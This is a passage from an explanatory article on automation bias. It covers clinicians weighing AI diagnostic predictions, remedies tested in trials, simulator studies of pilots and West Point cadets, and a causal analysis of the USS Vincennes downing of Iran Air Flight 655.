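| What the alarm should multiply them by | 16 | 1 |
| Correct odds | 2 to 1 (67%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
| What she multiplies them by | 2 | 2 |
| Her odds after the alarm | 1 to 4 (20%) | 2 to 3 (40%) |
| Correct decision | Follow up | Do not follow up |
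| Her decision | Do not follow up | Follow up |

For the first patient, she gives good evidence too little weight and probably misses the condition. For the second, the alarm adds no new information, but she counts the shadow twice and orders a follow-up she would not have ordered alone. Of 100 patients like the second, 25 have the condition. Following up all 100 leads to 75 needless follow-ups, while following up none misses 25 cases, which is as bad as 50 needless follow-ups because each missed case is twice as bad. The AI has made her decisions worse even though she gave its alarm only a quarter of its apparent weight.

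Telling the clinician to trust the AI more would fix the first mistake but make the second worse. She needs to know when the AI has detected something she missed.

Underweighting alone could not produce the second mistake. If the radiologist recognised that the alarm added no information, giving it a quarter of its proper weight would still leave her odds unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing an AI's prediction never worsens the decisions of a person whose only fault is giving it too little weight, because she adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. The losses they observed therefore require some other mistake.

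A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it, which on its own is a reason for concern. If the radiologist has already seen a suspicious area and put the probability at 60%, the AI's lower figure might reassure her because it comes from the same image. But if she treats it as an independent warning, she will become more worried. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although under the Bayesian model they should have lowered them.

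The model also implies that in 25.1% of readings, a radiologist who ignores the overlap will move in the right direction without going too far. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average error in these readings by 0.095, on a scale where 1 means being certain of the wrong answer. In another 22.5%, the model implies a move in the wrong direction, and the average error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52.4%, where the model allows for either result, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel out, leaving an increase of about 0.002, which is why the AI's predictions appear to have no effect on average.

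The explanation fits the data well, but the researchers inferred what each radiologist knew from the probabilities that the same radiologist gave without AI. They had not registered the comparison of models in advance, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Weights also differed between radiologists, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

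*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a separate experiment and suggestive signs of its other results in the radiologists' data. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) builds a theoretical model from the same two factors, how much a worker trusts the AI and how well she understands that its evidence overlaps with her own. Depending on the AI's ability and the amount of overlap, assistance can make her perform better than she or the AI would alone, make her perform worse than she would unaided, or leave her performing worse than the AI alone.

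### Remedies that researchers have tested

A good remedy has to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. One that makes them reject more advice of every kind will protect them from errors but deprive them of the benefit of an accurate system.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

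The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models, so it was a second piece of machine advice. The physicians may have become better at judging recommendations, or they may have followed the light. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and other models could probably spot them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make it too, and a green light would then make the physician more confident in a wrong answer. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it cannot show which helped.

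RSNA's account of the mammography study lists displaying the AI's confidence as one safeguard, but the study did not test it. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that such a display is not enough. Its radiologists saw the AI's probability for every condition, and the AI still made them less accurate when the probability indicated uncertainty. They had also studied 50 sample cases with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test.

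The evidence on explanations is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three kinds of advice for radiologists: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, and a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in place. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, perhaps because a written argument gives the reader something to check. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

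Clinicians could also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. For the trainee teachers in the first section, this helped mainly when the advice was wrong. The medical evidence is less direct. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues used this order to measure how beliefs changed, but did not test it as a remedy. Recording a first judgment cannot by itself solve the problem of overlap, because the radiologist in the example had already formed a view of the shadow when the alarm led her to count it again.

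In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms alone, then reassessed them with AI and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. These self-reports have the weaknesses discussed earlier, but they suggest that making a first judgment does not stop people from deferring afterwards.

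Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing cases between radiologists and AI instead. They calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from mistakes. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy gives radiologists at most 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's prediction, and the AI decides the rest alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to radiologists who see the prediction.

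Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025). With separate roles, no radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides alone. This is acceptable in the calculation because radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did worse on those cases than the AI did. The calculation covers one condition at a time and does not account for how radiologists might read differently once they know which cases reach them.

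### From the laboratory to the hospital

The size of the effects in these experiments depends partly on how often the researchers made the advice wrong. The simulated mammography system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the language model's advice was wrong in half. If inexperienced readers responded in the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be right in about 77% of cases, only three points fewer than with a perfect system. The 19.8% in the table is their accuracy when the system is wrong, and it doesn't measure how often that will happen.

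Readers might not respond in the same way, though. Frequent errors give them a chance to become suspicious, so each error from a more reliable system could be more likely to mislead them. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study probably had a similar effect. Trusting a system more after ten correct answers is sensible, so some of what the study calls bias may be reasonable inference from a record the researchers had arranged.

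How common cancer is among the patients also matters. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how a high share of cancers affects readers, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so a radiologist there has less reason to believe an alarm than one who has found cancer in every second case.

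Deliberate errors may also differ from real ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, the overseer's ability and the available means of intervening. An experimenter can choose how obvious an error is, but a real system tends to fail on particular kinds of cases, which may be the ones that clinicians also find difficult. Organisations can learn more about this by planting errors in daily work, a practice that a later section examines.

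Nobody is harmed when a participant misreads an old X-ray, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient. Agarwal and colleagues address this objection most fully. They offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results. Their participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had read the same X-rays for real patients. But a small bonus is a poor substitute for the fear of missing a cancer or being sued. That fear might make clinicians check more carefully, or make them unwilling to contradict a recorded AI finding.

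The protocol for the Pakistani trial justifies its design as naturalistic because physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, whereas the radiologists in the chest X-ray study spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. But a written case gives physicians facts that someone else has already selected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used such cases, while a doctor with a patient has to gather information and diagnose at the same time. In a consultation, bad advice could therefore affect which questions the doctor asks, as well as how she interprets the answers.

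In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. A radiologist may gain nothing from a second opinion on an obvious finding but benefit from a reminder to look at another part of the image.

Some evidence from practice suggests that wrong machine output affects patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Some of the clinicians might have misread the same traces without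 the automated reading.

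## Pilots and officer cadets in simulated decisions

Psychologists began measuring automation bias in the 1990s, in simulated cockpits. The person flying had instruments as well as a computer's advice, so an experimenter could take away the computer and leave everything else in place. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in an experiment they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

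### Flying with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They concentrated mostly on following a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

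Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It was right about 88 events, missed six and was wrong about six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, cite the published version of this result, in which people with the aid noticed 59% of these events, compared with 97% for people without it.

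The group without the aid shows what students would have done without it. They used the same joystick and faced the same events but missed almost none, so boredom and the demands of the joystick don't explain the other group's omission errors. Neither group received a message about these six events, so the difference came from having an aid that was silent, like the dark warning panel in the first section.

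The students with the aid also made commission errors, following 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students without the aid had no directives to follow, but judging by their total score, the researchers seem to have credited them with all six events.

| Average number correct | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
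| 88 events with a correct directive | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no announcement | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is slightly generous to both groups, because any button press counted as noticing the event.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with 11 ordinary events and hurt them on only six of the others. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added less than one point to that.

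### Failing to look

The students believed the aid was fallible. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

A person might follow a wrong directive because she never looks at the gauge, or because she looks and believes the computer anyway. Skitka tested these explanations with written scenarios in which 200 students saw both sources side by side. In one scenario, a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students made 18 choices, each with a different combination of the sources' stated reliability and the distance to an airport. They generally chose the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that commission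 errors, like omission errors, occur mainly because people do not check.

French and Lindsay describe an earlier simulator study that fits this explanation, a small NASA experiment from 1992 in which flight crews faced a similar engine problem. Three quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the engine it named, although the traditional indicators showed worse damage to the other one. Only a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist shut down that engine. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist discussed much less information before they acted.

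Students also preferred action in the scenarios. When one source recommended shutting down a nuclear reactor and the other indicated no problem, they tended to follow whichever source recommended the shutdown. In the flight experiment, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually gave students no reason to act or a reason to do something else. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action, which a wrong gauge reading could also have triggered.

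### A second person, a reminder and accountability

Skitka tested two remedies for people's failure to check, a second person and a reminder, with 144 students. Of these, 96 worked in pairs and 48 alone, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Neither remedy significantly reduced errors of either kind, nor did telling students in training that they must verify every directive.

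Teaching students about automation bias worked better. Those who learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed as many unannounced events as the others. The training may have helped only with directives because a directive reminds a trained person to look at the gauge, whereas omission errors occur when nothing on the screen prompts a check.

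The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) discusses paired studies of students and commercial pilots, in which participants who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this does not show that accountability made them careful. *Automation Bias*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. That result does not rule out a modest benefit. Similarly, outside aviation, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that reminding people who used a hiring tool that the final decision was theirs did not help.

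It may matter whether people are accountable for their results or for how they decide. Many researchers who study judgment prefer to hold people accountable for how they decide, because pressure over results can make them anxious and less flexible. The research on bail suggests that accountability for results can also give people a reason to follow a computer's advice, if they expect more blame for mistakes made against it. A pilot who instead has to explain which instruments she checked has less reason to follow the advice.

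### Cadets identifying aircraft

Military decision aids raise the same problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared civilians with 236 cadets surveyed in May 2025 at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. Each cadet judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets completed ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

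The cadet gave a first answer, saw a recommendation and could then change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. An on-screen description presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In a control condition, the cadet received no recommendation and could not revise the answer.

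The first answer gives an unassisted decision for every case, which the flight experiment could only estimate from a separate group. But cadets in the control condition had no second chance to answer, so the cadet experiment cannot show how often people would have changed their minds without advice.

Horowitz and Kahn had already given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. They found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who know a little about AI may therefore rely on it too much, while those who know more are better able to judge when to trust it. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey included very few people with a high level of factual knowledge.

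The comparison group for the cadets was 702 people from this survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison focused on the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated switching rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

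The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, meaning that the person rejected correct advice. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice in total, almost exactly the number counted. The "rejections" therefore probably include many people who kept a first answer that was already right.

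Assuming that half of the trials had correct advice, that advice changed about 11% of the cadets' answers and 10% of the public's, while wrong advice changed about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the public's. Correct advice cannot change an answer that is already correct, so these figures do not show that the public preferred wrong advice. The cadets switched to wrong advice less often than the public even though it probably contradicted them more often, since they had answered 77% correctly in practice, compared with the public's 52%.

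Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to this information. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, although in the experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, including training with AI, makes appropriate use more likely, but say they cannot definitively prove this. Every cadet had received such training, so the study had no untrained cadets for comparison. Once the researchers accounted for being a cadet, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality and were surveyed three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not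 depend on technological knowledge, but people in 2025 may have been warier of AI after more experience of its mistakes.

### From the simulator to a dangerous decision

Skitka's own results are a reason for caution about written scenarios. People who saw the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading together usually chose sensibly, but students who had to look for the gauge while following a target often did not. In practice, people fail to gather some of the evidence, and a scenario that presents all of it would not reveal that failure.

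In the 1992 simulator experiment, most of the flight crews with an automated checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine. Mosier and colleagues found in another study that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best. Experience helps a radiologist interpret the image, but a pilot may learn from many uneventful flights that the automation rarely needs checking.

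The simulated aid also failed more often than a reliable cockpit system would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The flight experiment may therefore understate how likely a pilot is to miss a rare failure.

Danger is the hardest condition to reproduce in a simulation. A cadet with seven seconds to answer is under time pressure, but nobody dies if she is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that stress, workload and time limits can worsen or reduce automation bias. A frightened operator might follow the computer's advice to save time, or reject it because it does not fit the attack she expects. Comparing two American air-defence systems, they also find that the Army's procedures for Patriot favoured the machine's judgment,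 while the Navy's procedures for Aegis favoured the human's. Tests of individuals cannot capture this difference between organisations.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Following a mostly accurate aid may be a sensible way to save effort. If the students in the flight experiment had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, the aid would have had to fail in about one event in five before they were better off without it. It is easier to defend calling the individual errors "bias", since the students knew that the gauges were always right and could have checked them. But checking took attention away from the joystick, and whether it was worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be.

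Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors. Checking is worthwhile when

0.05 × 0.8 × (cost of an error) > (cost of a check)

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from an error is more than 25 times the loss from a check. For example, a supply clerk's software might tell him which depot has a spare part. He can confirm this with a two-minute call, and going to the wrong depot wastes 30 minutes. Over 100 requests, the calls would take 200 minutes and prevent four of his five wasted trips, saving 120 minutes. He should follow the software without checking, although a researcher who counted his five errors might call them automation bias.

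Suppose an equally accurate aid labels aircraft as hostile or harmless, and an officer decides whether to fire. A mistake could kill everyone on board, which is far more than 25 times as bad as a short delay. The accuracy figure is also misleading if hostile aircraft are rare. If 20 of 2,000 aircraft are hostile, an aid that is right about 95% of each kind labels 19 of them as hostile, along with 99 harmless ones, so 84% of its warnings are wrong. An officer who fired on every warning would shoot down those 99 harmless aircraft, and a check would save about 79 of them.

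In a battle where half of the 2,000 aircraft are hostile, the aid correctly labels 950 aircraft as hostile and wrongly labels 50 harmless ones as hostile. Checking these labels would save 40 of the 50 harmless aircraft but delay the response to the 950 attackers. If losing the ship is as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft, and the check never clears an attacker by mistake, checking is worthwhile only if the delay would lose the ship in fewer than about 4% of those attacks. The officer therefore needs to know how common hostile aircraft are and how much time she has, and she may have to estimate both during the encounter.

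## The USS Vincennes and the airliner its own radar showed climbing

Captain Will Rogers faced a real version of the officer's choice on 3 July 1988. His cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Iran and flew towards it. Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was descending and transmitting a military code, but the ship's own equipment had recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. He fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

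Researchers can estimate how advice affects judges or radiologists by averaging over many cases. But Rogers made this decision only once, so any claim about what he would have done with different information has to rest on records and testimony.

### The last seven minutes

Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system, that showed the aircraft's altitude, speed and codes second by second. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, points out that the ship did not record its crew's conversations, so the team depended on memory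 for those.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that it was outside its air corridor, and that it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points.

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0647 GMT, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. An operator on the *Vincennes* classified the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile. About three minutes later, the crew member responsible for identification saw a military code and announced a possible F-14. Another operator then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large display.

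At 0651, when the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the crew of the *Vincennes* told the task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. The commander agreed, but wanted them to warn the aircraft first. They warned it repeatedly by radio and got no reply. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers still held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter. He decided to fire just after 0654, when it was about ten miles away.

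Rogers had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment around the command centre. He kept his display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. The large displays could not show altitude, but small readouts could. Rogers left the readouts to the operators and relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him, so he learned the aircraft's altitude only from what people told him.

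| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending rapidly |
| Transponder code | Civilian (Mode III, 6760) | Military (Mode II, 1100) |
| Speed | Rising to about 385 knots | Increasing, and 445 knots in a report after the event |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

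The military code wrongly attributed to the airliner came from a real signal. An operator queries an aircraft's transponder by selecting an area, which on this equipment did not move with the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals a long way that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The crew member who coordinated tactical information said he had queried the airliner again and received only a civilian code. This did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes transmitted civilian codes too.

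### A true report about the wrong aircraft

Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of descent. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose own readout should have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have reported the shrinking distance as the altitude. He also suggested, drawing on advice from Navy medical experts, "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator believed a fighter was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit that belief.

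Rogers disagreed. In a passage from his memoir that Roberts quotes, the medical team calls it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced, would all misread their displays in the same way. But Crowe pointed out that they may not have reached their conclusions independently. The coordinator was calling out his reports on a shared circuit, and some of the others may have remembered those reports rather than their own displays.

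A different explanation involves the track number that identifies each aircraft in the system. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, the *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131. The ships shared data, and the computer kept 4131 for the airliner. It then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

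Cox presents this as fact, but Fogarty stated that track numbers were not mixed up on the data link between the ships. Fogarty's own timeline gives the theory some support, though. At 0652, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the *Vincennes* later reported for the airliner. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the crew's recollections with the tapes and also found support for Rogers's view that a second aircraft was involved. A later paper, *The Vicennes incident*, explores the same possibility.

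The theory is also hard to reconcile with the timeline. Aegis dropped the number 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, so before 0653:45, and Crowe dates the coordinator's first report of descent after that. A reassigned number could explain why some of the crew remembered an earlier descent, but unless the times are wrong, it does not easily explain the coordinator's reports in the last half-minute.

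### Applying the test to each input

The unanswered warnings probably had the most influence, although Rogers's information about them was correct. A few minutes earlier, his crew had challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft 64 miles away. Its pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would stay clear, and the *Vincennes* did not fire on it. If the airliner's pilot had replied similarly, Rogers would very likely have waited.

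The airliner's silence was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. Its pilot was talking to air traffic controllers and, in Fogarty's view, probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. The ship's crew had little experience of challenging airliners. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft.

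The lack of fighter radar signals also influenced Rogers, who waited because of it when the aircraft was 20 miles away. One officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but the warning had no visible effect on his decision.

Crowe applied the counterfactual test to the crew's mistakes. He argued that without the false military code and the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. A civilian code would not have saved it, because an attacker might use one as a disguise.

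He also thought the false report of descent was unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision. At a press briefing covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he noted that the report came after Rogers had received permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. Even an aircraft at 13,000 feet, nine miles away, was low enough to attack. With a correct report, Rogers would still have faced a silent, unidentified aircraft flying straight at his ship and had almost no time to learn more.

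Crist, however, wrote that the adviser's last report, that the aircraft was rapidly descending towards the ship, "may have been pivotal".

### Does Crowe's reasoning hold?

Rogers received permission to fire at about 0651 but let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, even though he already had the F-14 report, the closing course and the unanswered warnings. Those inputs were not enough to make him fire at that distance. By the time he fired, the aircraft was much closer and his crew had reported that it was descending. Either change could have led him to fire, and because they happened together, we cannot tell which did from the order of events.

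The interval of 20 to 30 seconds is also uncertain. Two crew members remembered the altitude falling when the aircraft was about 20 miles away, which would have been roughly a minute and a half before launch. Crist wrote that the adviser gave Rogers a false account of the aircraft's movements during the final minute and 40 seconds. Even a report that arrives just before a decision can easily influence it, and the lateness of this one mainly shows that Rogers had little time to check it.

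Crowe's argument about the F-14 label has a different weakness, because he considers each mistake separately. If Fogarty's explanation of the descent reports is right, the coordinator misread or misreported the altitude because he was already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Without the false military code, he might never have reported a descent. The task force commander also gave the label as a reason for agreeing to the attack. Some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard one could have assumed it was for somebody else.

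"All else the same" is therefore ambiguous when one input affects another. If we remove only the code and keep the descent reports, we measure the code's direct effect on Rogers. If we also remove everything that followed from the code, we measure its total effect, the one that matters to someone deciding whether to redesign the transponder equipment. Crowe's reasoning comes close to measuring the direct effect, and the total effect could be considerably larger.

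He also mostly considered what would have happened without a false input, which is the withholding version of the test. For the reversal version, he would have had to consider what Rogers would have done if his adviser had said the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet. That report would have been evidence against an attack, whereas hearing nothing about altitude would have left the question open. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

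### When several inputs are each enough

Even if Crowe was right about each input separately, the mistakes together could still have decided the outcome. Suppose a captain will fire if he hears either that an aircraft is using a military code or that it is descending, and he hears both, falsely. Correcting either report alone would not stop him from firing, because he would still have the other. Each mistake therefore seems harmless when considered separately, but he would not have fired if both reports had been correct.

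Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the errors were not crucial individually and did not seem decisive even together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Fogarty's report, however, says that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone for his tactical information, which would have corrected the mistaken code and altitude at once.

A simple scoring rule shows how these opinions differ. Suppose the true facts, such as the closing course and the unanswered warnings, add up to five points in favour of firing. The false code and the false descent add two points each, for a total of nine. The result of correcting the mistakes then depends on how many points Rogers needed:

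| Points needed to fire | Correct the code only (7 points left) | Correct the descent only (7 points left) | Correct both (5 points left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 7 | Fires | Fires | Holds fire |
| 5 | Fires | Fires | Fires |

In the first row, either mistake is decisive, as Crist thought the report of descent might have been. In the second, neither mistake is decisive alone, as Crowe held, but the two together are. Carlucci's view corresponds to the third row. In the table, a corrected report adds no points. If a report that the aircraft was climbing instead subtracted two points, correcting the altitude alone would lower the total from nine to five, and Rogers would hold his fire in the second row too.

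The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that handles cases like the second row. It lets us change the background before testing an input. In simplified form, the steps for the false code are:

1. Check that the crew reported the code and that Rogers fired.
2. Suppose that nobody reported a descent. The total is seven, so Rogers still fires.
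3. Keep that supposition and remove the code as well. The total falls to five, and he holds his fire.

Without the descent report, the decision depended on the code, so the code counts as a cause. Repeating the steps with the two reports swapped shows that the descent report was also a cause. In the second step, the supposition must leave the decision unchanged as long as the code is in place. Without this restriction, we could invent a background in which almost anything looked like a cause.

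Halpern later revised the definition to keep the background as it really was. A cause is then the smallest set of inputs that would have changed the decision if they had all been different. In the second row, the two mistakes form such a set, so each is part of a cause.

The definition also handles backup reasons. Suppose the report of descent made Rogers fire at ten miles, but without it he would have fired at nine because the aircraft was so close. Under the ordinary test, the report made no difference to whether he shot the airliner down. Halpern and Pearl's approach lets us hold fixed the fact that he didn't fire at nine miles. If we then remove the report, he doesn't fire at all, so the report caused the shootdown.

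That may be the right answer about what caused the shootdown, but correcting the report would not have saved anyone on board. An organisation that wants to prevent another accident should therefore ask both whether an input contributed and whether changing it would have been enough.

The answer also depends on how we describe the inputs. In the third row, the mistakes are not causes if we treat the true facts as a single item worth five points. If we instead split that item into the closing course, worth three, and the unanswered warnings, worth two, then removing the course and the false code together leaves only four points. That is enough to stop Rogers, and removing either one alone is not. The code is then part of a cause, although nothing about Rogers has changed.

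We cannot work out from a definition how many points Rogers needed. He testified that the altitude was only one piece of information among many, but people are often wrong about what influenced them. His decision to wait at 20 miles is better evidence, but it does not show what he would have done at ten miles without the false reports.

Finding a cause does not settle who was to blame. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Cox notes that the *Vincennes* had crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders, to pursue the gunboats. The airliner would probably have reached Dubai if either side had acted differently.

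### Trusting the machine or ignoring it

Some writers cite the shootdown as an example of people trusting a machine too much. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. In her account, Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data. Brookings' *In the Loop* also claims that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data.

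The Department of Defense report contradicts an important part of this account. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and an operator attached the F-14 label by hand after hearing the report of a military code. Crootof adds that an F-14 is half the size of an airliner, but the ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size.

There is still some evidence of automation bias. The crew accepted a single military reading from the transponder equipment and kept believing it after later checks showed only a civilian code. If the reassigned track number also misled them, they trusted a correct reading that belonged to a different aircraft.

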